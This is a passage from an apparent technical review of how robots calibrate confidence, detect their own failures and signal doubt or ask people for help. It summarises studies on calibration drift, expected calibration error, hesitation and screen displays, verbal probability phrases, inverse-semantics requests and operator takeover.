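A robot can also change while its surroundings stay the same. Ward and colleagues list hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators behave among the reasons a threshold may stop matching its stated error rate. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) covers robots that must plan after being damaged, and calibrates its safety margin on 100 robots. The margin's guarantee does not extend to a robot with worse damage than those 100 represent. An additional check flags robots whose test movements give unusually uncertain results, but it isn't guaranteed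 to detect every robot with damage that severe.

Help from people also changes the robot if its policy is retrained on their corrections, as in Yuan and colleagues' system. The old threshold was set for the earlier policy. Even training meant to improve a robot's confidence estimates can alter its behavior. *CalVLA* trained a policy on the outcomes of its own attempts so that its confidence would better separate successes from failures. The separation improved, but the average task success rate fell, so engineers have to measure both after such a change.

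Help also removes information that recalibration needs. If a person takes over after an alarm and the task succeeds, nobody knows whether the robot would have succeeded alone, so the alarm can't be counted as correct or false. Over time, the recordings of unaided runs come mostly from situations in which the detector raised no alarm.

Sometimes the score itself no longer separates failures from successes, and moving the threshold only trades missed failures for false alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on tasks that were in their training data and tasks that were not. For the Mahalanobis distance, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone fell from 0.67 on the training tasks to 0.51 on the others, where guessing gives 0.50.

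### Averages that hide the dangerous cases

A detector can catch most of a robot's failures and still miss most of the ones that injure people. Suppose that in 40 of 50 failures the robot moves jerkily and drops something, and in the other 10 it smoothly pours hot water beside the cup. A detector that responds to jerky movement might catch all the drops but only two of the pours. It would then catch 84% of all failures but only 20% of those that could scald someone.

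Calibrating on pouring failures separately would require enough recordings of them, presumably made with cold water. Another option is to monitor the dangerous event directly. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets engineers write rules such as "if the gripper is holding an object, it must not drop it before the deposit box". The system recognizes each condition by comparing the current camera image with reference images, and a calibrated threshold sets how similar they must be.

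As with KnowNo, an unlucky calibration set can give a bad threshold. With 19 successful runs and a 5% level, about one designer in seven would get a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 10%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found the same problem in its experiments, where detectors met the bound on average but many individual ones did not. It uses a different type of guarantee, PAC-Bayes, which lets the designer make the chance of a bad detector as small as desired. Ren and colleagues' stricter cut-off for KnowNo serves the same purpose.

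### Preparing for change, and recalibrating at work

Some changes are predictable enough to include in the calibration data. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds runs with altered images or reworded instructions, which take experimenters little extra effort to make. These runs should help when a new lamp changes the lighting or someone phrases a request differently, but they can't cover changes that nobody thought to include.

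*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) calibrates a navigating robot's vision system for new rooms by treating each whole environment as one calibration case. The system draws boxes around obstacles, and a box that is too small could lead to a collision. For each environment, the method finds how much it must enlarge the boxes to enclose every real object from every viewpoint. It then picks an enlargement that is enough for most of them. This limits missed obstacles as long as new rooms are similar to those in the calibration set.

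A robot can also adjust its threshold while it works. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, did this for a robot that learns from a person's corrections. The robot predicts its next position and puts a margin around it. If the margin grows too wide, the robot asks for help. Whenever the person supplies a movement, the system checks whether it falls inside the margin and applies the update

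new margin = old margin + (γ/*p*) × (*e* − α).

Here *e* is 1 if the person's movement was outside the margin and 0 if it was inside, and α is the acceptable share of movements outside it. γ sets the size of each adjustment, and *p* is the probability of seeing what the person would do at that moment. If the person does nothing, the margin stays the same. Dividing by *p* makes the adjustments larger when feedback is rare.

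Suppose γ is 1 mm, *p* is 0.2 and α is 0.1. A movement outside the margin widens it by 4.5 mm, and one inside narrows it by 0.5 mm. Nine movements inside the margin therefore cancel out one outside, so the margin settles where about 10% of movements fall outside.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that carried a cup to a place its simulated expert preferred. The expert intervened at random about 20% of the time. When the preferred place changed, that share rose to about 60% because the robot asked for more help, compared with only about 30% under a method based on disagreement between copies of the policy. The robot that asked more also learned the new preference faster.

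In a test with a real robot arm wiping a marker line off a whiteboard, the person switched from straight strokes to a zigzag. The robot again asked for help more often, and after retraining it made a clearer zigzag than robots using two of the older methods. But the new method had no clear advantage when the only change was the simulated robot's starting position.

The guarantee for this method applies only in the long run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. It also concerns how often the person's movement falls outside the margin, not how often the robot fails. The method assumes that people always answer when asked and that their movements are correct, so if a tired operator becomes less careful, the robot will adapt to that too.

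Computing speed is unlikely to prevent more frequent recalibration. Podolinsky and colleagues can retrain their detector in about 7 seconds and recalibrate it in under 2 milliseconds, although they leave doing both during deployment to future work. Getting the outcome data is harder, because a threshold for missed failures can adjust only after someone has recorded a missed failure, and that failure may already have burned somebody.

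### Measuring calibration

Engineers can check a robot's calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort predictions into groups by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and plot each group's average confidence against the share that turned out right. The points fall on the diagonal if the robot is perfectly calibrated and below it if the robot is overconfident.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to a single number. It is the average gap between confidence and the share that was right, weighted by the size of each group:

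ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |share right − average confidence|,

where *n* is the number of predictions in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose a robot makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 42 right, or 70%. It makes another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 right, or 55%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

A robot can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be dangerously overconfident in a small group of predictions. If 1% of its predictions have 95% confidence but only half of those are right, they add just 0.0045 to the ECE.

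Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, used these measures for a device meant to support people with tremor or ataxia, a disorder of coordination. The device has to predict what the user is about to do, such as reach, pour or cut, before it assists the movement. Assisting the wrong movement could destabilize the user, while doing nothing is safer because the device then follows the user's own movement.

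In one study, researchers trained a network on recordings of 32 people in kitchens. From two seconds of gaze, hand and scene data, it chose among 20 common actions and "other", and was right about 40% of the time. Its confidence was far too high, with an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.403. Temperature scaling, which divides all the network's raw scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities, reduced the ECE to 0.071. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy, reduced it to 0.039. Neither method changed accuracy much.

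They then replayed the recordings through a controller that assists only when confidence is at least 0.5. Of the actions it allowed, 62% were correct without calibration and 80% were correct with temperature scaling. The paper calls this a 47% relative improvement, but the share of correct actions rose by 29% in relative terms. The 47% figure matches the relative drop in the share of wrong actions, from 38% to 20%.

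Part of the gain came from the calibrated controller assisting less than half as often. The network was no better at predicting actions, but a threshold of 0.5 now excluded many predictions that had been overconfident. Without calibration, changing the threshold had little effect until it was extremely high, so a designer could not have used the threshold to choose a level of caution.

The replay had no physical actuator, so nobody could feel a wrong movement and react to it. It also used the same data the researchers had used to fit the calibration, though this probably matters little because they fitted only one constant. A larger concern is that the people in the recordings moved smoothly, unlike the intended users. Gaus and colleagues recommend testing whether the calibration holds for those users, and possibly recalibrating for each patient.

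### Keeping the signal steady

Even a well-calibrated signal can switch on and off repeatedly when the confidence stays close to the threshold. If the confidence goes 0.49, 0.51, 0.48, 0.52, a controller with a single threshold of 0.5 switches three times. This could make an assistive device apply force in short bursts, and it makes an alarm produce a series of beeps that people may learn to ignore.

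Gaus and colleagues prevent this with hysteresis, using one threshold to switch on and a lower one to switch off. With thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45, the controller in this example never switches on. If confidence later reached 0.56, it would switch on and stay on until confidence dropped below 0.45. The controller also ignores further changes during a short refractory period after each switch.

For a failure alarm, the upper threshold should be the calibrated one. A run then raises its first alarm at the same moment as it would without hysteresis, so the guarantee still holds. The lower threshold only determines when the alarm ends. The refractory period needs more care, because a controller that ignores changes for a second after an alarm ends would also ignore a child reaching toward the arm during that second. A designer can avoid this by applying the waiting time only to switching the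 alarm off.

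## How should a robot show its doubt or phrase its request?

A robot with 20% confidence in its next action can display that figure on a screen, show it as a picture, say "this probably won't work", flash a light or slow down. Some researchers compare these signals by asking people what a signal meant or how it made them feel, and others by watching what people do. The two methods often give different results, and physical safety depends on what people do.

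### A picture or a pause

In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues, 2024), 36 people packed pills with a robot arm. The researchers told them that a factory mishap might have damaged some of the pills. For each package, the arm picked up a box of suspect pills, signaled how confident it was that they were fine, and put the box in. The participant added a box of unaffected pills, then either marked the package ready to ship or set it aside for testing.

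Half of the participants saw the robot's confidence on a phone attached to the arm. The screen showed 100 small pill boxes, without a number, and the share of bright ones matched the confidence. For the other half, the arm hesitated. At confidence *c*, the arm hovered over the box for 6 × (1 − *c*) seconds and then took 5 × (2 − *c*) seconds to carry it to the package. It paused for 4.9 seconds and traveled for 9.1 at 19% confidence, compared with 0.3 and 5.3 seconds at 95%.

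Everyone packed three batches of ten. The robot's confidence was mostly between 15% and 25% in one batch, mostly between 90% and 99% in another, and always 100% in the third.

| Result | Screen | Hesitation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of average confidence, low batch | 48% | 54% |
| Estimate of average confidence, high batch | 73% | 80% |
| Estimate of average confidence, 100% batch | 76% | 88% |
| Packages shipped out of 10, all batches | 4.7 | 7.0 |
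| People who shipped all ten at 100% | 7 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| People who changed a decision at 100% | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

Both groups could tell low confidence from high. Their estimates for the 100% batch were well below 100%, perhaps partly because the question asked for the robot's average "uncertainty" and some people may have answered it the wrong way round.

People with the screen shipped significantly fewer packages. Most said they had set a personal threshold, typically between 90% and 95%, and one explained that they would not give such pills to their own children. People who watched the arm hesitate described it as either confident or not, and did not mention thresholds. An earlier check suggests why. Online viewers who watched videos of the hesitating arm recognized low confidence at least 90% of the time but identified high or full confidence only 40% to 60% of the time, since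 a pause of a third of a second looks much like no pause.

Several people in the screen group distrusted the robot when it showed 100% for every box. One thought the results should vary if the robot was really checking. Few people in the hesitation group reacted this way, probably because an arm that never pauses looks like it is working normally.

Hesitation has a longer history in robotics. In *Expressing a robot's confidence with motion-based artificial subtle expressions* (2013), a robot turned slowly toward a person before giving advice it had low confidence in. Schömbs and colleagues also cite research in which a robot arm hesitates when it and a person have reached for the same object, to show doubt about who should go first. A worker who has learned that meaning might take a hovering arm as an invitation to reach in.

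### Why neither display is plainly safer

The smaller number of shipped packages does not by itself show that the screen is safer. The experimenters counted it as correct to ship a package if the robot showed 100% and to test it otherwise. By that standard, people who held packages back because they distrusted a constant 100% were wrong, and so was anyone who shipped a package at 95%.

The cost rule gives a different standard. If the robot is well calibrated, 95% confidence means a 5% chance of bad pills. If shipping bad pills is 100 times as bad as running a test, the expected loss from shipping equals that of 5 tests, so the package should be tested. If it is only 10 times as bad, the expected loss is half a test, and shipping is better. In the experiment, participants lost nothing by testing. The researchers did not vary the robot's accuracy, and participants could not check it. The skeptics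 would have protected patients if a tenth of the boxes marked 100% had contained bad pills, but they would have wasted tests if all of those boxes had been fine.

Pausing also slows the robot. The arm took about 14 seconds for a box at 19% confidence, compared with 5 seconds at 100%. That is fine for pills, but too slow for a robot whose grip is slipping. A screen can show doubt immediately, but it only helps a person who is looking at it.

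An action meant to show doubt can also suggest confidence. One participant in the hesitation group assumed that the arm would not pack a box it had no confidence in, but the arm packed every box. Several others were willing to leave the decision to the robot, although the researchers had asked the participants to decide.

In this study, participants shipped 8.4 packages on average in the 100% batch and 1.9 in the low batch, but their reported trust in the robot did not differ significantly between batches or displays.

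### Probability in words

Bartneck and Moltchanova (2020), in *Expressing uncertainty in Human-Robot interaction*, asked 297 native English speakers to turn 16 phrases into percentages and percentages into phrases. Many of the study's sentences were about driving, such as the chance that "your autonomous vehicle" avoids a collision. More than 70% of people ranked "almost certain", "better than even" and "almost no chance" in the same places, but they agreed less about the phrases in between. When the researchers predicted a person's percentage from the phrase, the typical error was about 22 percentage points. People reliably distinguished only between better and worse than even odds.

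"Probably not" caused particular trouble. When people rated how much certainty it expressed, the best prediction of their answer was 30% in a sentence about driving and 70% for the phrase alone. Someone who answers 70% may mean that the event is 70% certain not to happen, which is the same as a 30% chance that it will. The researchers suspect that the "not" confused people, and they advise against negative phrases.

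Words are also too coarse for many safety decisions. People most often chose "almost certain" for any figure above 85%. A robot with a 2% chance of failing and one with a 12% chance would therefore both be "almost certain" to succeed, but only the second should ask for help under the 7% threshold in the earlier example. Bartneck and Moltchanova recommend giving a number along with the words. Their survey measured how people interpret phrases, and they note that answering a questionnaire is not the same as acting on a risk.

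*Expressions of robot confidence and their effect on trust and acceptance* (2021) measured behavior, specifically whether people took a robot's advice. Twenty-six people played the shell game, in which a player guesses where an object is hidden, while a humanoid robot recommended an answer. The robot expressed its confidence through speech and facial expressions. The facial expressions were either pre-programmed or captured from a person's movements, and no two of the captured ones were identical.

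The robot's confidence strongly affected whether players accepted its advice. They were also more likely to trust it when it gave a figure, such as "I am 95% confident", than when it said "I am very confident". But they trusted the robot whether or not its advice improved their results. As with the software advice described earlier, a confidence figure can persuade people without improving their decisions. A vaguer phrase might do less harm if the figure is wrong.

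### A car that shows its confidence

Pedestrians have only a few seconds to read a car's signal. In *Uncertainty on Display*, 26 people in virtual-reality headsets walked across a simulated street at night as a driverless car approached. The car always stopped and then projected a green zebra crossing onto the road. In some trials, it braked smoothly while a screen on its front showed "Pedestrian Detected" and a confidence of either 90% or 20%. In others, it had no such screen and showed its confidence through changes in speed. When its confidence was low, it slowed from 11 to 2 meters per second, sped up to 7 and then stopped. When its confidence was high, the changes were gentler.

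Participants found the screen easier to notice and understand than uneven braking, and felt safer with it. Even when the screen displayed 20%, they tended to rate the car as more confident than the one that braked unevenly. The smooth braking probably contributed to this. Trials with a screen always had smooth braking and the others never did, so the results don't show whether participants liked the numbers or disliked the jerky braking.

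People did not always understand the number either. In interviews, seven participants thought it showed the car's confidence, six its accuracy in detecting them, and four its battery level. One at first mistook the display for an advertisement. Seven participants correctly read the uneven braking as hesitation, while others thought the car had a fault or had changed its mind.

A pedestrian who knows that the number means confidence also has to know what the confidence is about. In this study, it was the car's confidence that the person wanted to cross. A pedestrian can safely walk in front of a car that stops despite being only 20% confident of this, but not in front of one that is only 20% confident it can stop. The display also showed 20% beside a green crossing that invited people to walk, and the figure stayed the same throughout, although a real car would gather more information as it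 watched the person.

The study collected opinions through ratings and interviews. One participant would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, while another felt insecure even at 95%. Since the car always stopped, the results don't show whether a confidence display would keep people out of the path of a car that failed to stop. The paper also cites a study of delivery robots by Cumbal and colleagues, in which confidence displays made the robots seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures.

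### Eyes, icons and lights

People can misjudge whether they understand a robot's signal. *See What I Mean?* (Ebisu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 people passing through a university building. Each participant steered a small robot through a maze. The robot's map included walls the person could not see, and the person could see fires missing from the robot's map. The robot suggested directions and reported collisions using either icons or cartoon eyes, which were still for some participants and moved for others. These signals did not express confidence, but the study is useful because it measured understanding, success and opinion together.

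| Display | Understanding (0 to 2) | Mazes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Still icons | 1.40 | 56% |
| Moving icons | 1.32 | 50% |
| Still eyes | 0.84 | 71% |
| Moving eyes | 0.89 | 68% |

People understood icons much better than eyes but completed more mazes with eyes. Chance could explain the difference in completed mazes, because each display had fewer than about 20 attempts. The clearer signals may also have done harm, because the robot's suggestions did not account for the fires and people who understood an arrow could follow it into a fire.

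People trusted moving displays significantly more than still ones (7.9 versus 6.1), although movement did not improve understanding or success. People's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate significantly with how well they explained the display afterward. The pedestrians' intuitiveness ratings for the car's screen are therefore weak evidence that they read it correctly.

Research on robots' lights has mostly concerned how they signal a robot's status and need for help, not its degree of confidence. Morales, Carter and colleagues (2019) summarize some of this research in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*. People can interpret an unfamiliar robot's lights from patterns they already know, and lights can convey urgency. But in one study, people helped a robot more effectively through a phone app than through lights and buttons on the robot. A flashing light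 can show people that something is wrong, but they may still not know what to do about it.

### Choosing the words of a request

In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (2014), Tellex, Knepper and colleagues worked on this problem with small robots that assemble an IKEA table. Before and after each step, the software compares the actual scene with the one the plan requires. If a robot should be holding a table leg but isn't, the software looks up what a person could do to fix this, such as handing over the white leg on the black table. The robot then has to put that action into words.

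Software that follows instructions starts with a sentence and looks for the action it describes. Inverse semantics works in the opposite direction. The robot starts with the action it needs, tries many sentences, and estimates how likely a listener is to resolve each one to that action:

P(needed action | sentence) = fit of the sentence to the needed action / sum of its fits to all possible actions.

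The fit measures how well the words match an action and the objects it involves. To train the model, the researchers collected 326 requests that people wrote for filmed assembly steps.

Suppose a robot needs the white leg on the black table, and another white leg is on the floor. "Give me the white leg" fits both equally well, with a score of, say, 0.9, so the listener has a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 50% chance of picking the correct one. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" might score 0.8 for the correct leg and 0.1 for the other, which gives a 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1) = 89% chance. If the robot considered only how well each request fits the correct leg, it would choose the shorter one, because 0.9 is more than 0.8. Dividing by the total score across all possible actions penalizes ambiguity, so the robot uses more words when they help.

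In the first test of the requests, held online, people saw a picture of the scene, read a request and chose which of five videos showed what the robot wanted. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Method | Example | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | "Help me" | 21% |
| Template | "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
| Best fit | "Give me the white leg" | 52% |
| Inverse semantics | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 64% |
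| Written by the researchers | "Take the table leg that is on the table..." | 94% |

Saying only "help me" worked no better than guessing. Inverse semantics, which checks a request against the listener's likely interpretation, did much better but remained 30 percentage points behind the researchers' own wording. Many of its errors came from phrases that people confused, such as "near the black table" and "under the black table". The robot could use only a handful of prepositions. A current language model has a far larger vocabulary, but a fluent request can still describe two table legs equally well, so the check remains useful.

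A second test measured behavior with real robots. Sixteen people assembled furniture of their own and helped the robots when asked. Eight heard only "Please help me", and the other eight heard requests chosen by inverse semantics. The robots waited up to 60 seconds for help before moving on to another part of the job.

Specific requests raised the share of error-free interventions from 57.1% to 77.6%. The share that eventually succeeded rose from 70.3% to 80%, but this increase was not statistically significant, probably because people who heard a vague request could try several things within the minute. Excluding handover requests, the average response took 25 seconds instead of 33, although this difference could also be due to chance.

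Fewer wrong attempts could mean less time near moving robots, but the study did not measure contact or injuries. About half of the 102 requests asked the person to hand over a part, which brings fingers close to a gripper. People found handing parts over hard even after practicing. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* suggests that a robot could instead ask the person to put the part on the ground nearby. That would also be safer for fingers. The tested method chooses only the wording of a request, after the software has chosen the action. A designer who cares about injuries should therefore also compare the risks of different actions before the robot asks.

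### Asking people who happen to be there

Unlike people in the street, the participants in the furniture study knew that robots would ask them for help. In *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024), one participant assumed that the robot could do everything itself and so did not realize that it was asking for help. Ten felt that a pedestrian had no responsibility for the robot, and some thought they lacked the skills to help. Five moved away from the robot or avoided it when it approached them for help.

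Beliefs about what a robot can do also shaped responses in *More than just a Tool* (2024), a preliminary study of delivery robots with 12 participants. Four doubted that the robot could do its job, and this made at least one of them feel more obliged to act. Eight said they fully trusted its abilities, and one was sure that it could perceive everything and should have been able to stop. A person who expects a robot to stop has less reason to step aside and could get hurt. Eleven participants found it hard to communicate with the robot.

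The style of a request also affects how people respond. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* compared playful, spoken and emotional requests in virtual reality with 24 people. Playful requests made people more willing to help. Spoken requests seemed less polite and caused more discomfort. Emotional displays evoked empathy but lowered people's trust in the robot's competence. Speech may still be best when a robot needs something specific, since a playful gesture cannot identify one table leg among several.

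In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried out a playful way for a robot to ask for help in public places. They built a robot that looked like a delivery robot and staged situations in which it got stuck, for example in front of a puddle covered with leaves. Two lenses on the robot then flipped open. Anyone who bent down and looked through them saw the robot's camera image, with the confusing object highlighted, and a written request for help, which they could answer by speaking. The researchers chose this design so that people would help out of curiosity, without feeling pressured.

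In the first days, most people walked past and paid little attention. The researchers added a flagpole that waved and pointed at people, but engagement did not rise significantly, so they also tried a two-note beep. People's willingness to help in virtual reality may therefore be a poor guide to how they will respond in busy public places, where they are on their way somewhere. Being ignored does little harm when a delivery robot is stuck but in nobody's way, but a robot that needs help to prevent an injury can't depend on the curiosity of passersby.

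### When helping means reaching in

A request can also put the helper at risk. Morales and colleagues studied this with 64 people and Baxter, a large two-armed industrial robot that packed groceries for them. At one point, the robot failed twice to pick up a small cereal box. To help, a person had to reach into the robot's workspace and put the box in or under its gripper.

Half of the participants got this chance to help before they had seen any other failure. The rest had already seen two. First, the robot either threw a foam potato past their shoulder or swung its arm close to them. Then it either crushed a bag of chips or knocked the whole grocery bag to the floor. Of the 32 people who had seen no earlier failures, 26 helped (81.3%), compared with 19 of the 32 who had seen two (59.4%). The difference was only just statistically significant.

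The second figure is disappointingly low as a measure of willingness to help, but worryingly high for physical safety, because more than half of the people who had watched the robot throw something or swing its arm at close range still put a hand near its gripper. People did notice the danger, since 53 of the 64 visibly moved away during the throw or the swing. One participant described being wary of coming within reach and ready to dodge anything else it threw. But only 17 people said the failures had discouraged them from helping, and 11 of those helped anyway.

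Nobody faced much real danger, since the potato was foam and Baxter's arms are mechanically designed to be safe around people. Participants also knew they were in a university study, and 31 of them did not believe the failures were accidental. Some may have reached in because they assumed the researchers would not let them get hurt. Customers in a shop might be more cautious, or might make the same assumption about the shop.

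The robot's facial expressions did not significantly change how many people helped. When its screen showed expressions, including an angry face during the throw or the swing and a sad one when it needed help, 24 of 32 people helped, compared with 21 of 32 when the screen was blank. Some participants found the expressions ambiguous or did not notice them. When Morales and colleagues asked how the robot should tell people that something was wrong, 29 of the 64 participants suggested spoken or other audio messages, 14 suggested facial expressions and 10 suggested flashing lights. A robot can also use speech to tell people to keep their hands away, which neither a sad face nor a bare "help me" does.

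## Do operators take over at the right moments?

People who drive a robot from a distance help it by taking control, so they don't have to put a hand near its gripper, but they do have to judge when to take over. An operator who takes over too late may find the robot already in a ditch, and one who takes over too often does work that the robot would have done well alone. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) reports two experiments modeled on disaster response, in which operators who could switch between levels of autonomy navigated better than operators with a single mode, such as full manual control. If the robot also shows how confident it is, operators should be able to time those switches better.

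### Feedback during the drive

*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) tested this with a robot that became unreliable at different points in a run. Operators had to follow a route, avoid objects and finish quickly, while doing a camera task and reporting how much they trusted the robot. Their pay depended partly on how few objects they hit.

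Yanco's *Designing Robots for Humans* summarizes a comparison of 16 people who drove a robot with feedback on its confidence and 12 who drove without it. Those with feedback divided control between themselves and the robot better. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload. Trust in the robot did not differ between the groups.

Some of the extra switching is what a designer would want. An operator who takes over for an unreliable stretch and then hands control back switches twice, while one who never notices the problem doesn't switch at all. The workload is more of a concern, because an operator busy watching an indicator may miss an obstacle. Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. That would spare operators a display that usually shows nothing new, but it would turn the display into an alarm. If the robot then failed to detect a problem, the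 display would stay blank, just as it does when the robot is working well.

The two groups also differed in age, averaging 37 years without feedback and 22 with it. With only 28 people, age could account for some of the difference in how they switched modes. None of the four results concerns how many objects the robot hit, which is the measure closest to physical safety.

### A forecast before the drive

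A robot can also estimate its chances of success before it sets off. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested this online with 155 people in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a narrow grid to a goal, and could switch at any time between driving it and letting it drive itself. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the places it had already explored. Driving into a crater ended the task in either mode. Debris knocked the robot onto a random neighboring square only when it was driving itself, so anyone who saw debris near a crater had good reason to take over.

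To make the forecast, the software simulated 100 runs of each course. A run lost 1 point for every move, gained 100 for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a crater. The researchers treated any total below zero as unacceptable. The software then weighted the size of each total by how often it occurred, and compared the sum for the acceptable totals with the sum for the unacceptable ones.

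Suppose 90 of the 100 runs reach the goal in 30 moves and score 70, while the other 10 hit a crater after 20 moves and score −120. The successful runs contribute 0.9 × 70 = 63 and the failed runs 0.1 × 120 = 12, a ratio of about five to one. If half of the runs hit the crater, the successful runs contribute 35 and the failed runs 60. The software converts this ratio to a score between −1 and 1 and then to one of five labels. Scores within 0.25 of zero are labelled "fair", those above 0.75 "very good" and those below −0.75 "very bad". Participants saw the label in a sentence above the map, for example that the green robot had "good confidence in navigating to the goal".

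Nobody can check this label's calibration by counting how often "good" robots arrive, because the label isn't a probability of success. Its advantage over a probability is that it reflects how bad a failure would be. If the penalty for falling into a crater were 1,000 points instead of 100, the bad side in the first example would be 102 instead of 12, and the label would get worse even though the robot was no more likely to fall in. The cost rule treats severity the same way.

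Participants did about eight tasks each, some with a report and some without. One group saw informed reports, which came from the simulations. The other group saw reports with labels picked at random, to represent a robot that misjudges itself.

Robots with informed reports failed less often than robots with no report. The paper gives the size of this effect as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its test statistic implies about 0.15, which is small. The result is also less certain than it looks, because the test treated 904 tasks as independent even though each person contributed several. The robot's driving had a larger effect, about 0.36, when robots that chose half of their moves at random were compared with better drivers.

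People also aborted more tasks when they had a report, so some of the drop in failures may come from participants giving up on dangerous courses rather than driving better. Aborting a task still protects the robot from falling into a crater, but it is less helpful to someone waiting for the robot to bring medicine.

The bonus scheme affected these choices. Participants started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move they made themselves. Compared with letting the robot carry on, aborting was the better choice only if the chance of failure was above 60%. An operator whose robot might run into a person should abort at a far lower risk, so the study can't show how cautious operators would be with more at stake.

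### What people do with a bad forecast

Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their tests of failures and trust. They did include them when they measured who was driving. Their measure is

(moves by the robot − moves by the person) / (all moves),

which is 1 if the robot drives all the way and −1 if the person does. If the robot makes 24 moves and the person makes 6, it is 18/30 = 0.6.

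When the label was "bad" or "very bad", participants drove significantly more of the route themselves than when it was "fair" or better. But they tended to follow the label whether or not it was accurate, so a random "very good" would encourage them to let the robot keep driving even if it was heading for a crater. The experiment shows that accurate labels help, but the researchers didn't test how many more failures inaccurate ones caused.

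Even the informed reports may have been too optimistic for some robots. According to the paper, the 100 simulations used the robot's normal driving policy. If this was also true for the robots that moved at random half the time, their forecasts overestimated how well they would drive. A real robot with a worn wheel would have the same problem if its simulator assumed a new wheel.

Some participants also let the robot drive when it had just reported "very bad" confidence, though much less often. They may have been saving points, since they lost some for every move they made themselves.

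### When the forecast goes out of date

A forecast made at the start can't account for rubble that falls later. Repeating all the simulations every second would keep the forecast current but would take too much computing. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) have the robot repeat them only when something happens that it didn't predict.

The initial simulations predict the probabilities of different observations at each moment of the drive. When the robot makes a real observation, the software adds up the probabilities of everything less likely than what it observed. The sum is called the surprise index, and a lower value means a more surprising observation. Suppose the simulations predict that the robot will have covered 6 m on average by now, with a standard deviation of 1 m, but it has covered only 4 m. In a normal distribution,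 values at least two standard deviations from the average have a total probability of 4.6%, so the index is 0.046. If the threshold is 0.05, the index is below it, so the robot runs new simulations from its current position and reports a new confidence level.

A false trigger here only uses computing time. If the new simulations still come out well, the label stays the same and the operator can carry on with other work. This is an advantage over an alarm that sounds whenever something unusual happens.

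In the 2023 tests, a simulated robot chose among three delivery points and went to the one it was most confident of reaching successfully. When hazards moved partway through, a robot that reassessed its confidence made significantly more deliveries in 100 attempts than one that assessed it only at the start. The two did equally well when the hazards didn't move. No people took part, so the tests show only that the updated confidence was useful to the robot itself.

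In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) applied the method to a small wheeled robot in a laboratory. On a path with sandbags that the robot's simulator included, the robot's observations matched its predictions well, with an average index of 0.91. The average fell to 0.60 when the simulator didn't include the sandbags, and to 0.26 when a cardboard box blocked the way.

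The researchers then demonstrated the method ten times with the first author as supervisor. Each time, somebody put a box in front of the robot. The robot stopped, ran its simulations and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control. The robot then reassessed its confidence, reported "very good confidence" and finished the route.

The surprise check took only 3 milliseconds, but the full reassessment took 46 seconds on average in the simulated trials. In that time, a robot moving at walking pace would travel more than 60 m while the operator's screen showed an outdated label. The robot in the demonstration avoided hitting the box because the researchers had programmed it to stop whenever its path was blocked, regardless of its confidence.

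What the robot monitors also affects how early the warning comes. The simulated delivery robot compared the craters and dust it could see ahead with those it expected, so it could reassess before reaching them. The real robot compared its position with the predicted one, so it detected a mismatch only after it had slowed down or stopped. It could still ask for directions then, but it was too late to avoid whatever had slowed it down.

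A supervisor who wrote the software knows what "very bad confidence" means and expects the box, so other people might react differently. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a later study in which 21 people worked with a live robot that predicted its own abilities and updated the prediction as it explored. The aim was to see whether this helped them divide their attention between the robot and other tasks. The project's page has a note that more information is coming, but no results.

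### Asking only when help is likely to work

In these studies the operator watches the robot's confidence and decides when to act. Jiang and colleagues have the robot make part of that decision by choosing when to alert its operator. Many robots already do this with fixed rules. Under the rules Jiang and colleagues used for comparison, the robot alerted the operator if it moved less than 4 cm in more than 12 seconds, or if it explored no new ground for 10 seconds. Such rules detect that the robot is in trouble, but not whether it is about to free itself or whether a person could help.

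The new policy learns to make two predictions, each between 0 and 1. The first is how much progress the robot will make if it continues alone, which the policy learns only from periods when the robot drove without a person's directions. The second is how much new ground the robot will cover if a person steps in. This second prediction serves as *h* in the cost rule because it allows for help that doesn't work.

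The neural network that makes the two predictions also estimates the total future reward from sending an alert and from carrying on. The robot chooses the action with the higher estimate, rather than simply comparing the predictions with thresholds. Learning to make the predictions helps the network estimate both rewards more accurately. The network takes in the last 100 time steps of the robot's speed, position and progress, along with maps of nearby obstacles, so it can distinguish a brief pause from a gradual loss of progress.

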